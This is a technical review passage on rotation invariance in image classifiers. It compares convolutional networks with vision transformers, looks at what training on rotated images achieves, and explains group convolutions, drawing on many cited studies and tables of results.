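Comparing only two networks cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of accuracy. Gruver and colleagues measured the local equivariance error (LEE) of 410 ImageNet classifiers, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and MLP-Mixers of many sizes. In their best-known result, which concerns only shifts, transformers were as equivariant as convolutional networks of the same accuracy. They also found, again only for shifts, that model size, training data and training recipe can matter more than a filter designed to prevent aliasing.

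For rotation, they report that the error fell as accuracy rose in every family of models. A very accurate transformer or convolutional network therefore tends to have a lower error than a less accurate model of the other type.

Some of this trend may come from confidence. Gruver and colleagues compute the LEE from class probabilities, which hardly respond to the logits once a network is almost certain. For two classes whose logits differ by m, the probability p of the first class changes at the rate

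dp/dt = p(1 − p) · dm/dt,

where t is the angle. If m is 2, then p is 0.88 and p(1 − p) is 0.105. Doubling all the logits doubles dm/dt, but it also raises p to 0.98 and lowers p(1 − p) to 0.018. The rate falls to about a third of its old value and the LEE, which squares the rate, to about a ninth, although no predicted class has changed at any angle. (If m starts near zero, doubling the logits raises the LEE instead.) Accurate networks have fewer near ties, so they may have a lower LEE partly for this reason.

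The more accurate models may also have learned nothing specific to rotation. They were less sensitive to hyperbolic rotation too, which stretches an image along one diagonal and squeezes it along the other, although nothing in their training directly encouraged this. Gruver and colleagues suspect that accurate models learn to reduce aliasing, which would lower their error under many small distortions. That would help with a rotation of a fraction of a degree, but not necessarily with recognising an upside-down car.

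### Accuracy lost at 5 to 90 degrees

Maheshwari (2022), in *Performance degradation of ImageNet trained models by simple image transformations*, tested much larger rotations on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The four networks were pretrained and form two pairs, with similar accuracy on upright images within each pair. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each network lost. Rotation losses are averaged over clockwise and anticlockwise turns, except at 5 degrees.

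| Network | Upright accuracy | 5° | 10° | 25° | 45° | 90° | Flipped top to bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 0.6 | 1.6 | 6.7 | 15.1 | 26.2 | 24.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 76.6% | 0.6 | 2.2 | 7.4 | 16.7 | 29.9 | 29.6 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 0.5 | 1.3 | 5.1 | 12.5 | 24.9 | 24.2 |
| ViT-L/16 | 78.1% | 0.4 | 1.4 | 5.3 | 13.4 | 26.5 | 27.4 |

At 5 degrees the architectures are level. From 10 degrees up, the transformer in each pair loses more, and at 90 degrees the gap reaches 3.7 points for the smaller pair and 1.6 for the larger. The gaps of 0.1 and 0.2 points between ResNet-152 and ViT-L/16 at 10 and 25 degrees are small enough to be due to chance.

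The last column closely approximates the effect of a half turn. Flipping an image top to bottom is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees and then swapping left and right, and swapping left and right lowered each network's score by less than 0.3 points. By this estimate, a half turn lowers the transformers' scores by 3 to 5 points more than the convolutional networks' scores. Neither flips nor quarter turns need interpolation or filler, so artefacts from those steps probably do not explain the transformers' larger drops.

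At 25 degrees, size mattered more than architecture. ResNet-152 lost 1.6 points less than ResNet-50, and ViT-L/16 lost 2.1 points less than ViT-B/16, while the architectures differed by 0.7 points in one accuracy-matched pair and 0.2 in the other. Matching the networks by size instead would change the comparison. ViT-B/16, with 86 million parameters, is closer in size to ResNet-152 (60 million) than to ResNet-50 (26 million). At 90 degrees, it lost 5.0 points more than ResNet-152 and 3.7 more than ResNet-50.

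### Exchanging only the convolution or attention module

Convolutional networks and vision transformers differ in much more than their use of convolution or attention. To isolate the effect of that choice, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Demystify Transformers & Convolutions in Modern Image Deep Networks*, built one network and changed only the module that combines information from different positions. They compared two kinds of convolution and three kinds of attention. The accuracies below are for versions with about 30 million parameters.

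| Module | Which positions it combines | Upright accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Depthwise convolution | a fixed 7-by-7 square, with fixed learned weights | 82.2% |
| DCNv3, a deformable convolution | nine points, with places and weights that depend on the image | 83.3% |
| Shifted-window attention | a local window that shifts between layers | 82.3% |
| Halo attention | a local window plus a border around it | 83.0% |
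| Spatial-reduction attention | the whole image at reduced resolution | 82.1% |

Hu and colleagues trained every version on ImageNet for 300 passes through the data. They then rotated the test images from 0 to 45 degrees in 5-degree steps and measured consistency. DCNv3 was clearly the most consistent. The other four modules were close together, with halo attention slightly ahead beyond 30 degrees, so ordinary convolution did about as well as attention.

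DCNv3 may do better because it predicts where its nine sampling points should lie for each position. When an edge tilts, the points can follow it and collect similar values. The network has to learn this behaviour. The design does not guarantee it, because an ordinary convolution helps predict the points, and its output does not simply rotate with the image. Early in training, DCNv3 had no advantage and halo attention was the most consistent module, but DCNv3 improved quickly.

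Accuracy on upright images does not seem to explain DCNv3's lead. Halo attention was nearly as accurate, and slightly more accurate at two of the four model sizes that Hu and colleagues trained.

Training differed slightly between the two versions of the network. Hu and colleagues used batches of 4,096 images for convolution and 1,024 for attention, because large batches suit convolution, and they set the learning rate in proportion. The shared network also differs from the original vision transformer in that it begins with small overlapping convolutions instead of 16-pixel patches and averages its final feature map instead of using a class token. The experiment is good evidence about attention as an operation, but a standard ViT could still be less invariant than a ResNet because of its patches.

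### Positional encodings under rotation

The positional encoding may also affect how a transformer responds to rotation. *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* changed only this part of a small four-layer transformer. One version used the standard learned encoding, and the other used similarity-based encoding, which derives positional information from how similar the patch vectors are to one another. Both trained only on upright images. Each cell gives accuracy in per cent, with similarity-based encoding first and learned encoding second.

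| Test images | 5° | 10° | 15° | 30° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | 84.7 / 76.7 | 77.6 / 70.8 | 64.6 / 58.2 | 23.8 / 32.8 | – | – |
| Simple shapes | – | – | 97.3 / 76.8 | 81.0 / 72.3 | 63.5 / 69.8 | 39.5 / 40.5 |
| Computer-drawn digits | – | – | 86.2 / 66.3 | 56.9 / 34.4 | 31.5 / 12.0 | 18.7 / 3.0 |

Similarity-based encoding did better at small angles on all three sets. Learned encoding overtook it at 30 degrees on clothing and at 45 degrees on shapes, so the better encoding on those two sets depends on whether the test rotates images by 15 or 45 degrees.

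The advantage of similarity-based encoding on clothing images may have little to do with rotation. Between 5 and 15 degrees, accuracy fell by 20.1 points with similarity-based encoding and by 18.5 points with learned encoding. At 15 degrees, both versions kept 76% of the accuracy they had at 5 degrees. The 8-point lead at 5 degrees may already exist on upright images, but the paper doesn't report accuracy for those.

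In a fourth test, the networks had to report whether an arrow pointed up, down, left or right. At a rotation of 25 degrees, similarity-based encoding reached 82.5% and learned encoding 33.5%. This is the largest difference in the study, but it shows tolerance of small tilts rather than invariance. A fully rotation-invariant classifier could not do this task, because it would give the same answer for all four directions.

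The paper also proves that similarity-based encoding changes by at most a constant times the change in the patch vectors. To derive a bound that depends on the angle, the proof treats a rotation of the image as a rotation of each patch vector in its feature space. But rotating an image moves its contents across patch boundaries, which can change a patch vector sharply where there is a strong edge. The guarantee for small angles therefore does not apply directly to rotated images.

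Many newer transformers encode relative positions. DINOv3, for example, uses rotary encoding, in which the attention between two patches depends on their horizontal and vertical offsets. Shifting the image leaves these offsets unchanged, but a clockwise quarter turn changes an offset of three patches to the right into one of three patches down. *What DINO saw* replaced the encodings of DINOv2 and DINOv3 with a version of ALiBi (attention with linear biases), which reduces the attention between two patches in proportion to the straight-line distance between them. Quarter turns of a square grid preserve these distances, so this encoding is compatible with C4 invariance, although the patch embedding still is not.

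### Self-supervised and vision-language encoders

Many current systems reuse an image encoder trained on captioned images or on images alone. When Qiu and colleagues rotated letters, the features of CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-7B stayed similar up to about 30 degrees and then diverged, though SigLIP and the Qwen encoder kept relatively high similarity at larger angles. Similarity declined fairly steadily for English letters, but for some other scripts it fell and rose again as the angle increased, perhaps because certain characters look much like their original form when rotated by particular angles.

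All four encoders are transformers, so this experiment does not compare them with convolutional networks. Black strokes on a white background also have little in common with photographs, and the similarities are not normalised, so 30 degrees is not a general limit for these encoders.

A vision-language model may fail to recognise a rotated image even if its encoder produces similar features for the original and the rotated copy. Qiu and colleagues showed such models two pictures and asked whether rotating the first could give the second. Qwen2.5-VL-7B recognised only 2% of the rotated copies of printed letters, although its encoder's features changed relatively little. GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken, recognised 53% of the rotated letters and 99% of the rotated photographs. The question tests comparison and language as well as vision, so the answers do not measure the encoder's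 invariance.

In another test, the models had to name the pictured object, and nearly all their answers were correct. But each prompt contained the upright picture next to the rotated one, so a model could answer correctly without recognising the rotated picture.

*What DINO saw* provides indirect evidence about DINOv3. It trained linear models to predict a patch's position in the image from the patch's features, using 100 microscope images with no natural up or down. DINOv2's features explained at least 80% of the variation in position. This positional bias also appeared in DINOv3, despite its rotary encoding, and in a masked autoencoder, which learns by filling in hidden patches. It was much weaker in CLIP, EVA02 and the label-trained transformer DeiT.

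A feature with this bias, such as one that increases from left to right in every picture, does not turn with the image. This is a problem for outlining objects, where each patch matters, but it may not affect classification. Such a feature has the same average over the whole grid for every image, upright or rotated, so it adds only a constant to an averaged embedding. DINOv3 could therefore have a strong positional bias and still be a fairly invariant classifier. Rotation results for DINOv2 and SigLIP may not hold for their successors, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, because changes in training or positional encoding can alter how an encoder responds to rotation.

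### What differs besides the architecture

The four direct comparisons leave different things uncontrolled:

| Comparison | Upright accuracy | Size | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchacourt and colleagues | 70% and 80% | transformer about 25 times larger | ready-made weights |
| Gruver and colleagues | varies, and plotted against the error | varies | varies |
| Maheshwari | within 0.5 points in each pair | transformer 3 to 5 times larger | ready-made weights |
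| Hu and colleagues | within 1.2 points, or 3 for the smallest models | nearly equal | same images, different batch sizes and learning rates |

Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2024) argue in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* that comparing vision transformers with ResNets often puts convolution at a disadvantage, because the transformers usually get more advanced training and contain design elements that did not exist when ResNet appeared. Newer training recipes often include RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen distortions to the training images, and Gruver and colleagues note that rotation and shear are common in such procedures. A transformer may therefore have trained on rotated images that an older ResNet never saw.

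The amount of training data can have a similar effect. A collection of hundreds of millions of web images probably contains more tilted objects than ImageNet. If the transformer was trained on such a collection and the convolutional network was not, the transformer's higher invariance might come from the data rather than from attention.

Patch size affects how much a rotation changes the input to the first layer. When an image turns by an angle t, a pixel at distance r from the centre of a patch moves by 2r sin(t/2) relative to that centre. At 10 degrees, the corner pixel of a 16-pixel patch moves by 1.8 pixels, and that of a 32-pixel patch by 3.8. In the 7-by-7 filters of a ResNet's first layer, the corner moves by only 0.7 pixels. Later layers of a ResNet cover larger areas, so this difference does not show which network is more invariant overall. However, a result for 16-pixel patches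 may therefore not hold for 8-pixel or 32-pixel ones, and none of the four comparisons isolates the effect of patch size.

Confidence affects both the LEE and effective invariance (EI), and its effect is hard to predict from the architecture. Vishniakov and colleagues found that ConvNeXt was better calibrated on ImageNet than a vision transformer of equal accuracy, but *Beyond Overconfidence* found the reverse with other models. Vishniakov and colleagues also found that CLIP models were overconfident, while models trained with labels were slightly underconfident on some images. A comparison by EI could therefore favour CLIP even if its predictions changed just as often.

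### Why the studies disagree

The same networks can rank differently depending on the angle of rotation. In Maheshwari's tests, ViT-L/16 lost slightly less accuracy than ResNet-152 at 5 degrees but clearly more at 90. The LEE concerns rotations even smaller than 5 degrees, so it can show no disadvantage for transformers even when 90-degree rotations do.

The score also depends on which part of the network is measured. In the *SEIS* tests, a vision transformer's patch features had almost no invariance, but in Motyka's tests, a transformer's pooled features were the most invariant of six models.

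A worst-case score can also rank models differently from an average score. In the GeoRobust tests, a basic vision transformer was more accurate than a ResNet50 on upright images but much less accurate under the worst transformation found. By contrast, in the study of EI in 150 models, more accurate networks tended to score higher, partly because EI increases with confidence. A transformer could therefore rank above a ResNet by EI and below it by worst-case accuracy.

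### What a controlled comparison would hold fixed

The networks that Vishniakov and colleagues chose are a good starting point because they are closely matched. Their ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B/16 both reach 85.5% on ImageNet, have 89 and 87 million parameters, and need similar amounts of computation. Both were trained on the larger ImageNet-21K before standard ImageNet. The CLIP versions reach 66.3% and 67.0%. However, the researchers used existing weights, so they could not control the number or quality of the images each network was trained on.

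A stricter test would train both networks from scratch on the same images, with several random starting points for each. The augmentation should contain no rotation or shear, so that any invariance comes from the architecture and the training images. Researchers could give each architecture the same number of trial runs to find its best settings, because using identical settings for both might be unfair. For example, a learning rate that works well for attention may work poorly for convolution.

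Two networks with different architectures rarely reach the same accuracy when trained the same way, so researchers usually cannot match a single pair on both training and accuracy. They can instead save each network at many points during training and plot its rotation invariance against its accuracy on upright images. If the curves for the two architectures coincide, architecture affects invariance only through accuracy. If one curve lies above the other, that architecture is more invariant at the same accuracy.

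Both networks should average their final features before classification, so that the test does not compare a class token with an average. The test angles should run from 0 to 180 degrees, with the same interpolation and mask for both networks.

Further runs could then change one part of the transformer at a time. The results for DINOv2 without positional encoding suggest that the contents of the patches are the main obstacle to rotation invariance. If so, smaller patches should reduce the loss under small rotations, while a new positional encoding should make less difference.

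## What does training on rotated images achieve?

Training on upright photographs does little to make a network invariant to rotation. Rotation augmentation, which rotates the images during training, makes a classifier much more accurate on rotated images but usually somewhat less accurate on upright ones. It does not make the features of an image's rotated copies identical, and researchers disagree about how far the learned invariance extends to unfamiliar images.

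### What the training objective rewards

Ordinary training minimises an average loss ℓ(f(x), y), which is large when the network f gives the correct label y of an image x a low probability. Rotation augmentation draws a new random angle t each time the network sees an image, and minimises

average over images x and angles t of ℓ(f(R_t x), y),

where R_t rotates the image by t. The angles usually come from a uniform distribution between −U and U. If U is 180 degrees and training makes 300 passes through the data, the network sees each image at 300 angles, on average 1.2 degrees apart.

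Each term of this average compares the network's output for one rotated copy with the label, not with its output for another copy. With the usual loss, −ln p for the correct class, a network that gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 for an upright cat and 0.95 for a rotated one has losses of 0.01 and 0.05. Further training can reduce these losses only slightly, even if the network recognises the upright cat by its ears and the rotated one by its fur. The two outputs become similar because both approach a probability of 1 for the same label, but the embeddings can remain far apart.

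An invariance penalty compares the copies directly. Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023), in *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, minimise

task loss + ν · average of ½‖f(x) − f(gx)‖²,

where f(x) now stands for the logits, g is a rotation and ν sets the weight of the penalty. A network that gives the same logits for every image has a penalty of zero, so only the task loss keeps the penalty from producing a useless classifier.

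### A case where augmentation gives exact invariance

In *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks*, Duan and Montúfar (2025) proved that augmentation leads to exact invariance in a network whose layers are all linear and so amount to one matrix W. They assume that the loss is the squared difference between output and target, and that the training set contains every image at every rotation in the group, such as all four quarter turns.

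Rotating every input before applying W only changes the order of the terms in the augmented loss, so the total stays the same. Squared error is convex, so the loss of an average is never higher than the average of the losses. The average of W over all rotations is therefore an invariant solution whose loss is no higher than W's. Duan and Montúfar show that the best solution is the same one that a network with built-in invariance reaches, and that the penalized solution approaches it as the penalty's weight grows without limit.

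An experiment tested this on 1,000 small images of handwritten digits, each shown in four orientations a quarter turn apart. With augmentation, the part of W that violates invariance first grew and then shrank towards zero. With a penalty of finite weight, that part stopped short of zero. The network with built-in invariance used only a quarter of the training images and about a quarter of the parameters.

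The argument does not hold for ordinary networks, because averaging a nonlinear network over four rotations usually gives a function that only a larger network can compute. The original network may therefore be unable to represent the invariant solution. Duan and Montúfar observed that more expressive networks had more difficulty learning invariance from data. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) gives a theoretical guarantee for ensembles of many networks, but not for a single network.

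Convexity also makes it possible to estimate how much of the loss comes from a remaining lack of invariance. Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 at one angle and 0.5 at another. The average loss is 0.40, while the loss of the averaged probability, 0.7, is 0.36, so about a tenth of the loss comes from the difference between the angles. *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance* (2025) applies a similar measure to molecules, which have no upright position. Networks without built-in symmetry reduced this share of the loss to 2% or less within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps. Learning the symmetry was easier than learning the task, though this may not hold for photographs, where orientation helps to identify objects.

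### Cost and gain by angle range

*Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* contains the clearest test of different training ranges, in which VMamba-T was trained four times on ImageNet-100. VMamba-T is a state-space model, not a convolutional network or a transformer. It reads the image patches one after another along fixed paths and updates a running summary. The table gives its accuracy in per cent.

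| Training rotations | Upright | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.96 | 76.44 | 74.86 | 76.84 |
| Up to 30° either way | 87.80 | 77.82 | 75.72 | 76.96 |
| Up to 120° either way | 86.52 | 84.20 | 79.12 | 83.28 |
| Up to 180° either way | 86.50 | 85.34 | 85.18 | 85.00 |

Training on all angles raised accuracy by 8 to 10 points on images rotated by 90°, 180° or 270°, and lowered it by 1.5 points on upright images. If those three rotations are equally common, this training reduces total errors when rotated images make up more than about 14% of all images. It did not make the network invariant, since accuracy still varied with the angle, from 85.00% to 86.50%.

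Training with rotations of up to 120 degrees lowered upright accuracy as much as training with the full range, and it left the network 6 points less accurate than full-range training did at 180 degrees, which was outside its training range. With rotations of up to 30 degrees, upright accuracy fell by 0.16 points, or eight of the 5,000 test images, which could easily be chance. The gain at quarter turns was also small. The ablation did not test angles such as 20 degrees, where this range should help most.

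Outputs did not always become more stable as accuracy became more even. The same paper reports the squared difference between the outputs for upright and quarter-turned images, relative to the size of the outputs. This error fell from 0.450 without augmentation to 0.158 with rotations of up to 120 degrees, but rose slightly to 0.179 with the full range.

Training on rotated images probably lowers accuracy on upright ones because the network has to learn each orientation separately, not because of the blur and filler in the rotated images. The paper's equivariant version of the network, EQ-VMamba-T, gives the same output at every quarter turn, so it gives the same result for an image rotated by 100 degrees as for one rotated by 10. Its accuracy on upright images hardly changed, from 88.54% when trained without rotations to 88.48% when trained with all angles, even though its rotated training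 images had the same blur and filler.

The paper's standard training recipe includes AutoAugment, a set of image distortions that commonly contains small rotations. If the "none" network was trained with AutoAugment, it was also trained on some tilted images, which may make the comparison less clear.

Matching ablations for convolutional networks and vision transformers seem to be rare, but the nearest results suggest that the loss of accuracy from training on rotated images varies widely. ConvNeXt lost almost 8 points when Hölzl and colleagues trained it on images rotated by quarter turns. Engstrom and colleagues' ImageNet network lost 10 points when trained with random rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts, but none when trained on the worst of ten such transformations. Training on small rotations therefore does not always cause a large loss.

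Zaheer and colleagues trained a standard vision transformer on rotated handwritten digits. Its accuracy was 81.25% without augmentation and 91.67% with random shifts and rotations in steps of 45 degrees. The usual version of this dataset already contains one rotated copy of each training digit, so the gain comes from seeing each digit at more angles and positions. The comparison does not include accuracy on upright digits or separate the effect of rotation from that of shifts.

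Training on rotations can reduce accuracy much more in three dimensions, where there are many more orientations to learn. *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026) trained classifiers on point clouds, which describe an object by points on its surface. Widening the training rotations to 270 degrees in either direction about three axes lowered the DGCNN network's accuracy from 95.0% to 84.7% on unrotated objects, and from 87.3% to 72.0% on objects with added noise.

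### Invariant features without equivariant layers

Accuracy alone does not show how a network handles rotation, so Kvinge and colleagues applied their G-EED scores to ordinary and C8-equivariant convolutional networks trained on rotated digits. Lower scores mean more invariance or equivariance. The ordinary networks' embeddings and class probabilities became more invariant during training, but their inner layers did not become more equivariant after a brief change at the start. As a result, the ordinary networks came closer to the equivariant ones in their embeddings than in their inner layers. This fits Bruintjes and colleagues' finding that augmentation mainly changes the last part of a network.

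The channelwise score behind this finding would miss rotated copies of a filter in other channels, so Kvinge and colleagues also searched for them. They took parts of filters from AlexNet networks trained on digits, rotated them by quarter turns and measured the distance to the closest match elsewhere in the layer. In an equivariant network this distance is zero, because every filter occurs in all orientations. In the ordinary networks it stayed above zero, and training with rotation augmentation did not reduce it. InceptionV1, by contrast, has families of curve detectors in different orientations, perhaps because it was trained on a million varied photographs. The test also required nearly exact copies, at quarter turns only.

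In another experiment, on xView Maritime, a set of overhead pictures of ships in nine classes, Kvinge and colleagues trained five copies each of ResNet50, AlexNet and DenseNet121 with rotation augmentation and five without. They present the result as evidence that their score measures what it should. According to the figure's caption, a lower score means more invariance, so this interpretation makes sense only if the augmented networks scored lower. But they write that the networks without augmentation had consistently lower latent scores, which would mean that augmentation made the features less invariant.

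"Lower" is probably a slip for "higher". The paper makes a similar slip elsewhere, describing the equivariant networks' channelwise score as higher but concluding that they are more equivariant. The ship experiment is still weak support for augmentation because the text and the conclusion disagree.

### Starting from pretrained weights

Many developers start from a network trained on ImageNet instead of from random weights. Kvinge and colleagues compared both starting points on the ship pictures, using the same three architectures and LeViT192, with five networks in each group. After training, the networks that started from random weights had more invariant embeddings by the Euclidean score. The invariance of these networks tended to fall slightly during training, while that of the pretrained networks rose slightly.

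A plausible explanation is that ImageNet's photographs are upright, so a pretrained network first has to unlearn its reliance on orientation. The pretrained networks were still slightly more accurate. The softmax scores showed no clear pattern, so the finding applies to features and not necessarily to predictions. It would matter more to a developer who plans to reuse the embedding in an image search than to one who needs only the class.

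### Same answer, different reasons

Moskalev and colleagues argue that a network can answer correctly at every angle without having learned "genuine" invariance, by which they mean basing its decision on the same parts of the object each time. One of their three measures is the KL divergence between the class probabilities for an image and its rotated copy. Another is half the squared distance between the logits, as in their penalty.

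Their third measure compares saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect the network's answer. They compute one map for the upright image and one for the rotated image, rotate the second map back, and take the cosine similarity of the two. A score of 1 means the network relies on the same parts of the object in both images.

One experiment compared three small networks, each with five fully connected layers, trained on handwritten digits rotated by quarter turns, with the 9s left out. The first network had built-in invariance, the second relied on augmentation alone, and the third combined augmentation with the logit penalty.

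| Network | Accuracy | Logit difference | KL divergence | Saliency similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in invariance | 94.6% | 0.00 | 0.0 | 1.00 |
| Augmentation | 94.0% | 98.6 | 0.3 | 0.17 |
| Augmentation and penalty | 87.9% | 0.02 | 0.0 | 0.95 |

The network trained on rotated images was nearly as accurate as the one with built-in invariance, but it relied on quite different pixels at different angles. In a plot of its embeddings, rotated copies of one digit were far apart but still within the region of the correct class.

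The logit difference of 98.6 is less alarming than it looks. Two-class logits of (20, 0) and (34, 0) differ by 98 on this measure, but both give the first class a probability of almost exactly 1. The measure also grows with the scale of the logits. Saliency similarity does not have this problem, but it depends on how researchers draw the maps. Moskalev and colleagues kept only values of at least 90% of the maximum and then blurred the result, so a modest change in which pixels rank highest could greatly lower the score.

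The penalty made the basis for the network's predictions consistent across rotations but lowered accuracy by 6 points. In a parallel experiment with shifts instead of rotations, accuracy fell by 3 points. Moskalev and colleagues attribute the loss to a side effect they call spectral decay, in which the network becomes less sensitive to all changes in its input, not just rotation.

They derive part of this effect for a linear network W trained on the penalty alone. If ε = x − gx is the difference between an image and its rotated copy, the penalty is ½‖Wε‖², and gradient descent in very small steps gives

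W(t) = W(0) exp(−εεᵀ t),

where t is now training time. The response to ε fades away and the response to perpendicular directions stays the same. For example, if W starts as (3, 4) and ε is (1, 0), W approaches (0, 4) and its length falls from 5 to 4. The network's greatest sensitivity to any input change can therefore never increase. This does not prove that sensitivity falls in every direction, and the derivation ignores the task loss, which could raise it again. The stronger evidence is experimental: networks trained with any of three different penalties were considerably less sensitive to input changes than those trained with augmentation alone.

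An invariance penalty need not reduce accuracy. *Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion from Moskalev and colleagues, as its title indicates. They used small networks and a penalty strong enough to bring saliency similarity to at least 0.95, a demanding target. A weaker penalty on a larger network might preserve or improve accuracy while leaving saliency less consistent.

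### Does learned invariance carry over to new images?

If a network learns separate features for each orientation, those features may fail together on unfamiliar images. To test this, Moskalev and colleagues gradually blended their test digits into pictures of clothing. The KL divergence of the augmented network rose quickly, even while the pictures were still mostly digits. It stayed low for the network with built-in invariance and for the one trained with the penalty, though the penalty-trained network's low divergence may be partly because it responds weakly to all changes.

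Kvinge and colleagues found more transfer in convolutional networks. They tested the networks trained on rotated digits with noisy, blurred and inverted digits, handwritten characters from other alphabets, and greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. By the Euclidean latent score, the augmented networks were only slightly less invariant than the C8-equivariant ones, and both were far more invariant than untrained networks. Augmentation had therefore taught the trained networks something about rotation that was not specific to digits.

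The softmax score gave a different order. The untrained networks came first, probably because their outputs barely change with the input, followed by the C8 networks and then the augmented ones. Suppose an untrained network gives one of two classes a probability of 0.50 for one image, 0.51 for its rotated copy and 0.52 for an unrelated image. The KL divergence between the first two outputs is only about 0.0002, although rotating the image changed the output half as much as replacing it did. A stable output on unfamiliar images is therefore evidence of transfer only if the network also distinguishes those images from one another.

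Invariance learned on some classes may also fail to transfer to other classes in the same training set. In *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) rotated each image in a set of Japanese characters once, by a random angle, and varied the class sizes from 5 to 4,828 images. The trained networks were much less invariant on the small classes. Showing those classes more often during training reduced the problem but did not remove it.

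The pattern remained when every class had the same number of original images and the larger classes only had more rotated versions of them, so the number of different characters was not the main cause. Ordinary photographs seem to show a similar effect. In *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, rotating images by 90° lowered accuracy by 39% for aquatic birds, most of which had the same pose in the training pictures, but much less for invertebrates, which appeared at many angles. Applying rotation augmentation to every class avoids this problem, because even a class with five photographs then appears at new angles on every pass through the training data.

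In other experiments, invariance transferred well to new objects. *Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training* (2021) trained networks on computer-generated objects and tested them on new classes. Training on as few as 50 objects from 10 classes was enough, and rotation invariance learned on buses also held for chairs. When the networks had to pick the matching object out of five, they were right about 90% of the time for every transformation except a change of viewpoint, for which they were right about 70% of the time. The training had to include the transformation being tested, since training on other geometric transformations did not help.

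Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024), in *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, pasted cut-out objects onto nature scenes to control every transformation, including rotation. They trained a network on 30 objects, froze it and trained a new classification layer for 30 others. In most cases, the features kept much of their invariance on the new objects. How well the network did on the new objects often depended at least as much on whether the first task had taught the invariances needed for the second as on the architecture or the amount of training data. Learning the wrong invariance could hurt performance. For example, a network trained to ignore rotation would probably struggle to read the direction of arrows.

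Part of the disagreement may come from what the studies measure. Moskalev and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues found poor transfer in class probabilities, while Speicher and colleagues found good transfer in features. Kvinge and colleagues found that augmented networks did better on features than on probabilities. A classification layer trained on digits can turn a small change in the features of a shirt into a large change in its output. Earlier augmentation may therefore help someone who reuses the features with a new classification layer more than someone who applies the old classifier to unfamiliar images. The kind of network could also matter, since fully connected layers lack the shared filters of convolutional ones.

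### When a limited range is better

The training range should cover the rotations that the classifier will encounter, plus a small margin. A wider range uses training passes on angles that never occur. For example, if a camera tilts by at most 10 degrees, the useful training images are those within 10 degrees of upright. Over 300 training passes, a network sees each image in that range about 100 times with rotations of up to 30 degrees, but only about 17 times with rotations of up to 180 degrees.

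A limited range is also necessary when large rotations change the label. A 9 looks like a 6 turned by 180 degrees, so if both classes rotate by up to U degrees, their training images start to overlap once U exceeds 90. The share of 6s and 9s in the overlap is 2 − 180/U for U between 90 and 180. Half of the images in the overlap belong to each class, so even the best classifier gets half of them wrong. Rotations of up to 90 degrees therefore cause no errors in these two classes, rotations of up to 120 degrees cause at least 25%, and the full range causes 50%. (This treats a 9 as an exact upside-down 6, which is only roughly true of handwriting.)

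Tissue slides and overhead images need augmentation over the full range of angles, because every orientation is equally likely. Augmentation may help less with these images, since the training set already varies in orientation. In *Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks*, VMamba-T also learned to outline the objects in a scene. Quarter turns lowered its average overlap with the correct regions from 40.2% to 16.0% on ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes, but only from 42.6% to 41.7% on LoveDA, a set of overhead images.

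## Can rotation invariance be built in or added without retraining?

Training on rotated images does not guarantee that a network will classify a new image the same way at every orientation. A developer who wants a guarantee can build rotation invariance into the layers, but this requires training a new network. A developer can instead keep a trained classifier and either average its predictions over rotated copies of the image or turn the image upright before classifying it. On a pixel grid, built-in layers and averaging can both give exact invariance to quarter turns, but not to the angles in between.

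### One filter in four orientations

The C4 group convolution of Cohen and Welling learns one filter and applies it in four orientations, at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees counterclockwise. Each filter therefore produces four response maps. Suppose that the four responses at one point of the image are

(5, 1, 0, 2).

Now turn the image counterclockwise by 90 degrees. The pattern at that point moves to another place in the frame and also turns by 90 degrees. The 90-degree copy of the filter differs from the upright copy by the same turn, so it now multiplies the same weights by the same pixel values as the upright copy did before, and gives 5. In the same way, the 180-degree copy gives 1, the 270-degree copy gives 0 and the upright copy gives 2. At the pattern's new position, the responses are

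(2, 5, 1, 0).

This happens at every point, so a quarter turn of the image rotates all four maps and moves each one to the next place in the order. The four responses have a maximum of 5 and a mean of 2 both before and after the turn. If the network takes the maximum or mean over orientations after its last convolution and then averages over positions, the result is the same for all four orientations of the image.

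Filters in later layers have to deal with orientation as well as position. Suppose one of them responds to a horizontal edge at the top of its window together with a vertical edge on the right. After a counterclockwise quarter turn, the horizontal edge has become a vertical edge on the left, and the vertical edge has become a horizontal edge at the top. To rotate this filter, the layer turns its grid of weights and also moves each weight to the next orientation map. Cohen and Welling write the operation as

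[f ⋆ ψ](g) = Σ_h Σ_k f_k(h) ψ_k(g⁻¹h),

where f_k is the k-th set of input maps, ψ is the filter, and g and h each stand for a position together with an orientation. An ordinary convolution has the same form, but with positions only. The four maps of one filter must also share a single bias, because separate biases would let the network treat the orientations differently.

The network's final output is invariant whether it takes the maximum over orientations after every layer or only once at the end, but doing so after every layer discards how the parts of an object are turned relative to one another. On rotated handwritten digits, Cohen and Welling measured an error of 5.03% for an ordinary network, 3.21% with a maximum after every layer and 2.28% with a single maximum at the end.

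Replacing the convolutions of a nine-layer network with C4 group convolutions also reduced the error on the upright photographs of CIFAR-10, from 9.44% to 8.84%, or from 8.86% to 7.67% when training included mirror images and small shifts.

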